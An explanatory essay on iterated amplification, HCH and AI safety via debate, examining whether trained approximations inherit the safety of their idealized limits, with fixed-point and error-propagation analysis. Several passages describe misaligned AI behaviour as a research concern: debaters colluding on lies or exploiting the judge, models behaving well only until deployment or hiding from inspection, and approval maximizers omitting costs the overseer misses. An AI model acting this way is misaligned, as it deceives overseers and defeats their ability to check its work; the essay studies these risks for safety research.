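# Idealized limits and trained approximations in iterated amplification and AI safety via debate

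## What are amplification and debate, and what ideal does each rely on?

Iterated amplification and AI safety via debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot perform or check. OpenAI researchers published a paper on each in 2018, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both. The methods belong to a field now called scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to a system that is better at the task than the person giving the feedback. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from many copies of the current model, and the model then learns to give those answers on its own. In debate, two models argue before a judge, and the one that argues better gets the reward.

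The safety argument for each method is about an idealized limit, which is what training would produce with perfect optimization and unlimited resources. The limit is an unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves for amplification, and a pair of debaters who both play perfectly for debate. Real training will only approximate these limits, and showing that a limit is safe does not yet show that its approximation is safe.

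Both amplification and debate address tasks for which a good training signal is hard to get. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or say whether a car is driving well. But nobody can reliably judge a system's work on an economic policy or the security of a large computer network just by looking at it. Later outcomes, such as economic growth over the following years, provide some feedback, but far too slowly to learn from. The usual alternative is a short-term proxy such as user satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

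Ajeya Cotra describes the same difficulty as a trade-off in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme. A model that imitates a human expert stays within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits its ability. A model that optimizes freely for a broad goal isn't limited in this way, but the result could be disastrous if the goal is even slightly wrong. Amplification and debate both try to exceed the ability of a human expert while keeping human judgment as the standard.

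### One round of amplification

Christiano and his co-authors illustrate amplification with a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A human expert, H, cannot judge well unaided which design is better, so H asks the current model, X, three smaller questions: how useful each design would be to riders, what each would cost in total, and what could go wrong with each. X answers them one at a time. H reads the answers, weighs a shorter commute against a higher construction cost, and writes a verdict.

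That is the amplification step, and H working with several copies of X is usually written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). In the distillation step that follows, the original question and H's verdict go into a training set, and X learns to produce the verdict directly, without subquestions. Both steps then repeat with the improved X as the assistant.

At the start X answers at random, so its help is useless and H can handle only questions that a person can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. With an assistant that is good at easy questions, H can then answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. By the time anyone asks about the transit designs, X can give a sensible answer about total cost because H answered that question in an earlier round, with help on what comparable projects had cost and how expensive maintenance would be. Each round splits a question only once, so the depth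 comes from repeating the rounds. Christiano and colleagues point out that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because the amplified human remains a useful teacher as long as splitting helps at all.

Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. To pick a move, AlphaGo Zero runs a computationally intensive search that consults a neural network many times. It then trains the network to predict what the search would pick, and searches again with the improved network. The analogy holds except that Go's rules determine who won, while amplification has no outside score. The standard for a good answer exists only in how H splits questions and combines the answers to the parts. If H weighs pros and cons badly, nothing later in the loop will correct it.

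If distillation lost nothing, X would answer after each round exactly as the amplified human had. After one round, X would be as good as H alone. After two, it would be as good as H with three assistants, each as good as H, which makes a tree of four people. With three subquestions per question, the tree would have (3<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)/2 people after *n* rounds, which is 13 after three rounds and 29,524 after ten. If the rounds continued forever, the tree would be infinitely deep.

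Paul Christiano (2018) calls this object HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016. A person answers questions with access to a machine, and the machine gives exactly the answer that the same person would give with access to the same machine. This definition is circular, and making it exact takes a fixed-point equation. Informally, it describes one person consulting copies of that person, who can consult further copies.

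One might think HCH is safe because every node in the tree is a human doing a modest piece of work, and no component has aims of its own. One might think it is useful because large organisations manage things that none of their members could alone. Christiano offered HCH as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", while acknowledging that it had many problems. Some of them appear in *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 post in which he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Some parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely. Amplification may also make some kinds of error worse with every round.

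HCH is the limit of the version in which the model copies the amplified human's answers, which Evan Hubinger calls imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Christiano and his co-authors suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified human and train X to maximize it. That approach has a different limit. Because human time is expensive, their training scheme also adds a second model, H′, which learns to split and recombine questions the way H does and then generates the training data in H's place. So X approximates an amplified H′, which approximates an amplified H.

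### One short debate

The rules of debate fit in a few lines. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set them out like this:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
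5. Each agent tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she resigns and Bob wins.

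The judge's opinion changed with every reply, and an early verdict would have been made without knowing a fact that one of the debaters knew. The judge also saw very little of what could be said about Alaska and Bali, because a debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because two capable opponents chose it, each looking for the other's weakest point. This is why Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through. By changing her answer, she would concede that Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

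Debate is a zero-sum game in which a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The design depends on each debater having something to gain from exposing the other. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters were instead rewarded for seeming honest, they could collude on a consistent pair of lies, since nobody has a prior definition of honesty to check them against.

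To see what perfect play means here, suppose that Bali really is the better choice and that skilled argument always brings the judge round to it. Then only the opening answers matter. Alice's scores are as follows (Bob's are the same with the sign reversed):

| | Bob answers Bali | Bob answers Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers Bali | 0 | +1 |
| Alice answers Alaska | −1 | 0 |

A debater who answers Alaska can do better by switching to Bali, whatever the other debater answers. If both answer Bali, neither can do better by switching. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both debaters to give the right answer, Bali.

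A debate can legitimately be reduced to a table like this. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) separates the choice of answers from the argument that follows, and uses the standard theorem that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoff. Each cell can therefore contain the expected payoff for a pair of opening answers under optimal argument. The theorem doesn't establish whether those answers are true. Truth wins in the vacation table because of the assumption about the judge. If no argument could overcome the judge's fondness for Alaska, the same reasoning would lead both debaters to answer "Alaska".

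So the proposal needs that assumption about the judge, or something like it. Irving and his co-authors make it a central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they also hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They hope, too, that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step) can find approximate equilibria when the agents train against each other, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

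The two proposals are closely related, and Irving and his co-authors say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both use a tree of questions too large for any person to read. In amplification a human decides which subquestions to ask, while in debate an opponent with a motive to find the flaw decides where to look, which can require much less depth. For example, finding the best of 1,024 vacation destinations by comparing pairs takes an amplification tree ten levels deep. A debate needs only two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins.

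### The argument the two proposals share

Stripped of its details, the safety argument is the same for both methods and has three premises:

1. The ideal is safe and useful.
2. Training comes close to the ideal.
3. Whatever comes close to the ideal keeps its safety.

It follows that the trained system is safe. Much depends on the last premise, which I call the inheritance premise.

Most of the early enthusiasm and mathematics went into showing that the ideal is good, which does not establish that training gets near it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory largely analysed the game between debaters who already know how the judge decides, and left out the learning. The existence of a winning strategy for the honest side does not mean that training can find it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026)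 tests debate as a way of training models on feedback from an AI judge. In discussing current models and protocols, it predicts that debaters will end up exploiting the judge by default unless designers restrict what they can do. This is a problem for the ideal as much as for training, because perfect players will use any trick that reliably fools the judge.

The inheritance premise is that if HCH is safe and the model is almost HCH, then the model is almost safe. This premise is easier to overlook because it sounds like common sense.

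In the transit example, even if HCH answers every question correctly and training yields a model that agrees with HCH on 99.9% of them, the model could still get every question about signal safety wrong. Suppose the city asks 100,000 questions over the life of the project. Most are about timetables, ticket machines and platform widths, but 100 ask whether a proposed signal change could let two trains onto the same stretch of track. A model that gets only those 100 wrong meets the 99.9% standard exactly, yet it would approve every dangerous change. A model whose 100 errors fall at random across all 100,000 questions also meets the standard, but the expected number of signalling questions it gets wrong is only 0.1.

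The two models are the same distance from the ideal by the measure used in training, if each question counts equally. They would also be hard to tell apart by testing, because a random sample of 1,000 questions would turn up about one disagreement with HCH for either model. Such a test would require HCH's answers, which nobody has.

Real errors might cluster in this way because rare questions contribute little to the average, so training does little to correct errors on them. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more generally that training for average-case performance can fail to control the probability of rare, seriously harmful events. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* raised a similar objection to amplification, arguing that alignment depends heavily on what a system does in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first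 step might fail to preserve alignment. Someone replied in the same thread that the model would indeed handle unusual situations less well, but that they hoped it would at least remain corrigible in them, meaning open to correction by the people in charge of it. They acknowledged that even this was uncertain.

Debate has a similar problem, with closeness to equilibrium measured in points. Suppose Alice lies on one question in a thousand, Bob catches her every time, and both are otherwise honest. Under the scores above, her lies lose her an average of 0.001 points per debate. She could gain only that much by always being honest, and Bob cannot improve at all, so the pair is within 0.001 points of equilibrium. The central claim is true in this example, since Bob can easily refute every lie. But Irving and his co-authors note that after training, the system can give its opening answer without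 running the debate. Users would then receive Alice's lies without Bob's refutations.

Irving et al. write that no practical system can reach optimal play in debate, so approximately optimal play is what matters. They hope that debaters near equilibrium will also be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". Christiano's post on HCH treats the exact version as unattainable and defines variants that a real predictor or learning algorithm could realize. He says it is unclear whether those variants would still reflect the human's judgment.

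A stricter standard of closeness could rescue the inheritance premise. If the model had to match the ideal on every question, or at least never do anything disastrous that the ideal would not do, the signalling example would be ruled out. But the premise that training comes close would then be harder to support, because ordinary training works on averages and gives little reason to expect closeness of this kind. Recent theory on debate has also moved between average-case and worst-case standards. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, so even the ideal allows exceptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees under a stronger notion of equilibrium. Trained debaters would still have to get close to this improved ideal, and the guarantee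 would have to hold despite any remaining gap.

The alternative is to keep the weaker, average-case notion of closeness and restrict how people use the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its argument requires that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that approximate equilibria have low error rates, and that the system is used only where a small number of errors cannot do unacceptable harm. A system that answers questions about platform widths might meet the last condition, but one that approves railway signalling changes would not, unless another safeguard prevented wrong answers from affecting the trains.

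## What exactly is the HCH limit, and could training reach it?

Written as an equation, the description of HCH as "a person consulting copies of that person" can have many solutions or none, although the phrase suggests one definite thing. Anyone who argues that HCH is safe therefore has to specify which solution they mean.

Let *M* be any model that answers questions, and write Amp(*H*, *M*) for the human *H* answering with calls to it. Both *M* and Amp(*H*, *M*) take in questions and give back answers, so one can ask whether they are the same. HCH is a model for which they are:

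*M* = Amp(*H*, *M*)

Mathematicians call such an *M* a fixed point, because amplifying it changes nothing.

### Many solutions, or none

Suppose *H* has no idea how to answer a question, forwards it unchanged to *M*, and repeats *M*'s answer. The equation then requires only that *M*'s answer equal itself, so any answer is a solution.

The same problem can arise with less lazy people. Suppose *H*, asked how many passengers a new transit line would carry, first asks how many homes developers will build near the stations. Another copy of *H* gets that question and first asks how many passengers the line will carry. Each step seems reasonable, but a busy line with many new homes and a quiet line with few are both consistent pairs of answers.

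A reader of Christiano's post on HCH raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that when questions can lead back to themselves, fixing *H* still leaves a class of solutions. He wrote that if one of them is bad, someone has to work to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own.

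There may also be no solution. If *H* forwards a yes-or-no question to *M* and then gives the opposite of *M*'s reply, no definite answer is consistent. Random answers get around this: if *M* says yes with probability *p*, then *H* says yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two agree at *p* = 1/2. With finitely many possible questions and answers and a cap on the number of calls *H* makes, a solution in random answers always exists. The probabilities of *H*'s answers vary continuously with those of *M*'s, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point. The theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique or sensible.

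Even if distillation lost nothing, training wouldn't necessarily find a good solution. On the forwarded question, the model would never change the answer it gave at random before training. On the transit question, suppose the untrained model happens to predict many passengers and few homes. After one round it predicts few passengers and many homes, after two it returns to its original prediction, and it keeps alternating between them.

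### Giving each question a budget

The usual fix is to make sure that every chain of questions ends. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that *H* ask only questions "smaller" than the one it received, in some well-defined order. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a more mechanical method, taken from Christiano's implementation of ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification. Each question comes with a budget, which is the number of calls to a human that may be used to answer it, including its subquestions. When *H* asks a subquestion, it decides how much of its budget may be used for the answer, and the calls actually used are subtracted from that budget.

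Ought's example is 351 × 5,019. With a budget of seven calls, *H* might ask for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, allowing each up to three calls. *H* would then add the two replies and one more 5,019 to get 1,761,669. *H*'s own work counts as a call, so every subquestion has a smaller budget than the question it came from.

It follows by induction that each question has exactly one answer at each budget, provided *H* always does the same thing in the same situation:

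1. With a budget of 1, *H* has nothing left for subquestions and must answer alone. There is only one answer *H* would give.
2. Suppose every question has a single answer at every budget below *b*. With a budget of *b*, *H* can ask only questions with smaller budgets, so there is only one reply that each can bring. *H*'s own answer is therefore settled too.

If *H* sometimes acts at random, the same argument shows that the probabilities of *H*'s answers are determined. The tree contains at most *b* people. If a person with a budget of 100 forwards a question unchanged, and each copy does the same, the copies get budgets of 99, 98, 97 and so on, until the last one has one call left and has to answer.

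That "something" may be worthless. The transit loop now ends in an unaided guess about either passengers or homes, depending on whether the budget was odd or even (if each person passes on all the remaining budget). The person who always contradicts the reply will say yes at one budget and no at the next, so the answers approach no limit as the budget grows. Budgets guarantee a unique answer at each finite size, but this carries over to an unlimited version only for questions whose answers eventually stop changing as the budget grows.

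Ought treats HCH as the limit where the number of calls is unbounded. For real systems, it would like a stronger guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough. Whether this holds depends on how people actually split questions, so the definition of HCH doesn't settle it.

### What training would have to achieve

When imitative amplification trains a language model, a natural loss to minimize in each round is

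*L*(θ) = E[ −log *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *q*) ]

Here *q* is a question drawn from the training distribution *D*, *a* is the answer that *H* gives with help from the previous model, and θ is the parameters of the new model. The loss is low when the new model assigns high probability to the amplified human's answers. It reaches its minimum when, for each question, the model gives every answer with the same probability as the amplified human does.

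This minimum concerns only questions that can appear in *D*, because a question that never comes up in training doesn't affect the loss. The tree contains many questions that no user would think to ask. For example, somebody checking a transit plan may need to know whether the switch motor at a particular junction freezes in winter. As the model improves, *H* can also give it harder subquestions, so the training data must keep expanding to cover them. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger accordingly describes HCH as the limit of training a perfect predictor on all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

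For a single question, the requirement can be much weaker. Suppose its tree is finite, and *M* agrees with Amp(*H*, *M*) on every question in the tree. At the bottom, *H* makes no calls, so *M* gives *H*'s answers. One level up, *H* receives those correct answers and *M* matches what *H* does with them, and so on to the top. *M* therefore gives HCH's answer to the original question, even if it is wrong about everything outside the tree. For a tree of 13 people, this argument requires *M* to answer every question in the tree exactly, which means at most 13 exact answers. After even one error, whether the top answer still matches HCH's depends on whether the people above notice the error or happen not to need that reply.

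The model also has to be large enough. In each round it must do by itself what *H* did with several copies of the previous model, and eventually the amplified human may do things that a model of that size can't reproduce. If so, the best available imitation is no longer HCH, and its quality depends on how the loss function measures closeness. For example, such a model might learn the style of an engineer's report on tunnelling more easily than the geology behind it.

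Christiano's more practical definition starts with a prediction algorithm *P* and defines HCH<sup>*P*</sup> as *P*'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH<sup>*P*</sup>. This differs from *P*'s best prediction of what HCH would say, because the human being predicted here consults a fallible machine. HCH<sup>*P*</sup> can't be more capable than *P*, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

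The remaining requirement is enough rounds, which is separate from accuracy, although "the limit" can refer to either. With perfect distillation, ten rounds give a tree ten levels deep. Questions that need only ten levels then get exactly the answer HCH would give, and more rounds wouldn't improve it, so unlimited depth may be unnecessary. If the number of rounds stays at ten and the errors shrink to zero, the model approaches an exact ten-level tree. But the definition doesn't guarantee that adding rounds brings the model closer to HCH when the error in each round stays the same. Extra rounds may even move it further away, depending on how errors pass up the tree. An argument that assumes both unlimited rounds and zero error therefore can't be applied to a system that has reached neither limit.

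Low loss also does not show why the model gives the answers it does. Hubinger contrasts a model that chooses outputs by how close they are to HCH's with one that chooses outputs by their consequences. The second model might give *H* simpler and less useful answers, because a human who has read them is easier to predict in later rounds. It might also behave well only until it is deployed.

To catch such models, Hubinger considers having the amplified human inspect *M* from time to time with tools for looking inside it. An alternative is to include the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in the training loss. Inspection may come too late, after a deceptive model has learned to hide, while training against the estimate may produce a model that merely looks harmless to the overseer. If a model can imitate HCH perfectly and convince the overseer that it is harmless, the two schemes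 have the same theoretical limit, but Hubinger points out that they could behave quite differently with finite data. A developer therefore couldn't choose between them based on a proof that their shared limit is safe, even a complete one.

### Rewarding answers that people approve of

Many proposals replace imitation with approval. *H* rates the new model's answers with help from the previous model, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to get high ratings. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification. In the limit of perfect optimization, the new model gives whichever answer *H* would rate highest.

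That limit is generally not HCH. Suppose *H*, with help, would write a decent memo on the two transit designs and would rate it 7 out of 10. A perfect imitator writes that memo, while a perfect approval maximizer searches everything it could write for a text that *H* would rate 10. That text might include a comparison with another city that *H* would never have thought of, or it might get the same rating by leaving out the cost of moving a sewer in a way that *H* doesn't notice.

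*H* has a model's help in judging the memo, but an earlier version of the process trained that model to win approval. Hubinger describes the limiting tree as alternating between humans and models, with each model maximizing the approval of a human who consults an older model of the same kind. HCH contains only humans, so one can reason about it by asking what people would do. Showing that the alternating tree is safe would require predicting how powerful optimizers behave at every level, which Hubinger considers quite difficult.

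Hubinger notes that HCH could be the limit in one special case, where *H* decides on an answer before seeing the model's and then rates the model's answer only by how close it is to *H*'s own. In practice, though, *H* still reads the model's answer while rating it, and a persuasive answer could change *H*'s view of what counts as close.

Developers still have reasons to prefer training on approval. People can often recognize a good idea that they could not have produced, so systems trained on approval may be more capable, and they may learn faster from each example. Christiano defines a version of HCH for this case too, max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learner maximizes the evaluation of a human who consults max-HCH. He thought this version could probably match the capability of the underlying learning algorithm. This complicates the safety argument, because the version most likely to be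 capable enough has the least understood limit.

Imitation doesn't keep optimization out entirely either. A person inside HCH who can't solve a problem directly might tell the copies below to generate thousands of possible plans and return the most convincing one. Humans would then be running the same search for approval inside the tree. To rule this out, *H* would have to follow instructions against such searches, but the tree might then be unable to solve some of the problems people wanted it for.

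### Would exact HCH know enough?

Even if training reached HCH exactly, the safety argument would still assume that HCH is capable, and in one formal sense it is very capable. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that a tree of people with limited time can solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in the length of the question. To find the computer's state after some step, *H* asks for its state one step earlier and for the symbols it could be reading, then applies a single rule. Each question refers only to earlier steps, so there are no loops. This result is for "weak" HCH, which allows only questions and answers. "Strong" HCH, in which people can also pass around references to other copies and continue a conversation with them, can solve any problem that a computer can solve at all.

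The proof requires people who apply the rules without error and a very deep tree. A computation of 2<sup>50</sup> steps, split this way, has more than a quadrillion levels. If perfect distillation adds one level per round, no training run will reach that depth. The proof also assumes a known algorithm for the problem, but for a question like which transit system a city should build, finding a sensible procedure is most of the difficulty.

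A reader asked Christiano what he expected from a more modest tree, with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thinking each. Such a tree would involve about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years, of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to start with no calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if people could pass around references to data. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day in the tree would look like. The question is fair because each person has only one day, so any understanding of calculus that the tree acquires has to exist in the messages between people who never learn it individually.

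In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to say what HCH would have to know to be safe. He is concerned about a computation *C*, such as a trained neural network, that knows something the overseer does not and can use it to trick the overseer. He calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than every computation only slightly less powerful than itself, under any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. For example, a chess program never states a belief, but one can infer from its moves that it "believes" Black is winning.

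To define "better informed", Christiano compares two sets of expectations, 𝔼<sup>1</sup> for the overseer and 𝔼<sup>2</sup> for *C*, from the standpoint of an observer with expectations 𝔼. The overseer dominates *C* if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼<sup>1</sup>, 𝔼<sup>2</sup>)] = 𝔼[𝔼<sup>1</sup>[*X*] | Φ(𝔼<sup>1</sup>, 𝔼<sup>2</sup>)]

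Suppose *X* is the number of signal failures on a railway next year. HCH's estimate is five and a neural network's is twenty. If HCH dominates the network, an observer who sees both estimates should still expect about five. If the network's estimate would move the observer towards twenty, it reflects useful information that HCH's estimate does not, so HCH does not dominate the network.

This is a demanding standard, because HCH can't dismiss a heuristic just for being mysterious. If the network has predicted past failures well, the observer has good reason to trust it, so HCH must be able to work out whatever the network has learned. Christiano sketches how HCH might do this in an easy case, where the network reasons from a few hidden rules. HCH checks that the rules explain the past data, concludes by Bayes' theorem that they are probably true, and uses them to make the same predictions.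 If the network instead simulates a room atom by atom, HCH must also work out which atoms make up Alice and Bob before it knows what the simulation implies about them.

A harder case would be a theorem-proving network that worked the way the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. He produced results by flashes of intuition, and later mathematicians verified most of them without learning to think as he did. A tree of people might be able to check such a network's theorems but have no way to produce them. Working out how the network found them could also take far more effort than running it, whereas Christiano wants the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than *C*. Hubinger likewise says that imitative amplification would fall short if important tasks needed flashes of insight that a tree of humans could not replicate.

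Critics of problem factorization, the strategy of splitting a hard problem among many workers, argue that large organisations already work this way and are often dysfunctional. An intelligence service, for example, exists to condense a huge amount of information for a few decision-makers, much as HCH would, and it seems to work no better than other bureaucracies. The people at the top don't have time to settle every ambiguous case, so people lower down make many of the judgement calls.

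Defenders of HCH reply that real employees have their own careers and interests, while every copy of *H* wants the same thing, and that labour in the tree is free. These differences are real, but whether they matter depends on what holds organisations back now. If the main problem is office politics or a shortage of staff, HCH would avoid it. If the main problem is the difficulty of telling which piece of work led to a good or bad result, a billion loyal copies of *H* would still have it. Ideas could also spread through the tree because they are catchy, even if no copy had selfish motives. The comparison with bureaucracies is suggestive at best, since no organisation has ever consisted of copies of one person, but the defenders haven't shown that loyalty and free labour remove the main obstacle.

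### People who see only a small piece

The case for HCH's safety is simpler than the case for its ability. Hubinger argues that designers can control what the people in the tree do, and so should be able to ensure that all the optimizing comes from those people. He accepts that they could still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

This could happen, for example, if *H* reads something harmful. A long and unusual document might contain a misleading philosophical argument, or a threat, that leads one copy of *H* to work against the others. That copy could then repeat the text in its replies and questions, which would spread the corruption. With enough copies reading enough strange material, even a rare failure becomes likely. Christiano thought that HCH would not be universal if people could receive arbitrary complex inputs, because some would lead to bad behaviour. In *Towards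 formalizing universality* he imagines restricting each person to a set of inputs small enough that they can behave reasonably on all of them.

Ought describes an extreme version of this, in which a person might receive a sentence as one reference to its first word and another to the rest, with each word split in turn into its first letter and the remaining letters. *H* decides which references to open and may never see the whole sentence. If reading all of it would make *H* malfunction, the tree may still be able to analyse it safely in pieces.

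But people can use much of their knowledge only when they see the whole problem. A thousand railway engineers who each look at one switch may miss a danger that one engineer might see at a glance in the full track layout. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of Christiano's approach, has worried about how human judgment changes when each person sees so little. Christiano concedes that restricting the inputs removes knowledge a person can use only on large inputs, and so violates universality as he defines it. He suggests judging universality from a correspondingly limited point of view, but admits that this risks begging the question, since someone still has to decide whether the limited view is good enough.

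The people in the tree could try to make up for lost knowledge with explicit procedures. In the extreme case, each person would apply one rule from a manual, as in the proof about EXP. It would then matter little that they are human, because they could carry out a harmful program as faithfully as a harmless one without anyone seeing enough of it to object. Ought proposes letting *H* retrieve a record of the whole tree and ask other copies to check it for mistakes that nobody could see locally. But it also notes that reasoning about a huge computation in small pieces may require the same ability that the tree was missing.

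Another reply is to instruct people not to run programs they don't understand. On this view, the instruction may make HCH less capable, but it doesn't make HCH unsafe. But this makes safety too easy to achieve. A tree of people who refuse everything except simple arithmetic is perfectly safe but useless, so calling HCH safe means little without specifying the person, the instructions and the tasks the tree can still do. Christiano accepts that a more guarded human makes the system less capable, and the open question is whether a prudent human can have both safety and ability.

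Christiano offers no proof that such a human exists, and in *Towards formalizing universality* he is more doubtful about the systems that training could produce. These would use limited optimization instead of perfect optimization, helped by tools for inspecting *C* or by training the overseer jointly with *C*. He expected none of them to be universal unless the corresponding ideal was. He also thought that none was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism, even if HCH was. He still studied the ideal first, to find out what universality requires before taking on the difficulties of training.

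## How do distillation errors grow from one round to the next?

Suppose exact HCH is safe and capable, and each round of training copies the amplified human almost perfectly. The model still makes a few mistakes, and the next round trains on answers that depend on them. After ten rounds, the model may be close to a ten-level HCH or far from it, depending mostly on how many subquestions *H* asks and how often a wrong reply makes *H*'s own answer wrong.

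### One recursion for depth and rounds

After the first round, the model imitates *H* alone, and each later round adds a level to the tree being imitated. A mistake from an early round therefore sits low in the tree that the final model imitates, and summing errors over rounds is the same as summing them over levels.

Let *e*(*d*) be the probability that a model standing in for a tree with *d* levels below the root gives a wrong answer, meaning one that differs in substance from the answer an exact tree of that depth would give. This can happen in two ways:

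1. The amplified human's answer was right, but distillation failed to reproduce it. Call the probability of this new error ε, or at most ε.
2. The amplified human's answer was already wrong because of a bad sub-answer. *H* asks *k* subquestions, each reply is wrong with probability at most *e*(*d* − 1), and a wrong reply spoils *H*'s answer with probability *L*.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

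*e*(*d*) ≤ ε + *kL*·*e*(*d* − 1)

At the bottom there are no sub-answers, so *e*(0) ≤ ε. Substituting the formula into itself gives

*e*(*d*) ≤ ε(1 + *kL* + (*kL*)<sup>2</sup> + … + (*kL*)<sup>*d*</sup>)

Suppose the distillation error is ε = 0.01. If *H* asks for three parts of a construction budget and adds them up, any wrong part makes the total wrong, so *k* = 3 and *L* = 1. With five levels below the root, the sum in brackets is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364, the number of people in the tree. The bound is then 364ε = 3.64, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

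The bound is loose, but failure is still likely if the errors are independent and never cancel out. The chance that at least one of the 364 answers is wrong is then 1 − 0.99<sup>364</sup>, or about 97%. To lower the bound at the root to 1%, each distillation step would have to fail on at most one in 36,400 questions.

Now suppose a wrong reply spoils *H*'s answer only one time in six. With three subquestions, *kL* = 0.5, and the sum in brackets stays below 2 however many terms it has. The error therefore stays below 0.02 at any depth. The bounds for ε = 0.01 are:

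| Levels below the root | *kL* = 0.5 | *kL* = 1 | *kL* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.0175 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.0188 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.0197 | 0.06 | 3.64 |
| 10 | just under 0.02 | 0.11 | 886 |

So a modest difference in how *H* uses the replies matters more than a large improvement in distillation. At ten levels, the last column is still 8.86 even if distillation becomes a hundred times more accurate.

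*L* is low when *H* can notice a mistake or when the decision doesn't depend on it. If a tram beats a metro by a wide margin, an error of a few per cent in one cost estimate won't change the decision. But *H* asks subquestions in order to rely on the replies, and amplification adds the most when *H* couldn't have worked out the replies alone. Those replies are also the hardest for *H* to check. A tree in which no single reply matters much is robust, but it is unclear what most of the people in it contribute.

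*L* is also not a fixed property of the person at the top. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how often a model adopts a wrong answer from an outside source. Among sources with the same error rate, the worst is one that makes the mistakes the receiver was already inclined to make. This is a concern for amplification because the assistant learned its answers from the person who now reads them, so it may share that person's mistakes. The concern is greater when the reader is a model trained to imitate *H*.

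### Asking three times

The obvious remedy is to ask each subquestion more than once. Suppose three assistants answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with error probability ε, and *H* takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which has probability 3ε<sup>2</sup>(1 − ε), or if all three are, which has probability ε<sup>3</sup>. The total is

3ε<sup>2</sup> − 2ε<sup>3</sup>

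For ε = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about one error in 3,400 questions instead of one in 100.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail with probability ε. His basic part is a "majority organ", which has three inputs and outputs the value that most of them carry. If each input is wrong with probability at most η, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This is the recursion above with *k* = 3 and *L* = 1, and von Neumann drew the same conclusion from it, that accuracy becomes impractical or impossible in a machine with long chains of operations.

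He then considered a special case, in which the three inputs ought to carry the same signal and their errors are independent. The bound falls to

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η<sup>2</sup> − 2η<sup>3</sup>)

If ε is below 1/6 and the error starts below one half, repeating this step brings the error to a stable level above ε. With ε = 0.01, that level is about 0.0103. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error approaches one half from any starting value, and the output no longer depends on the input.

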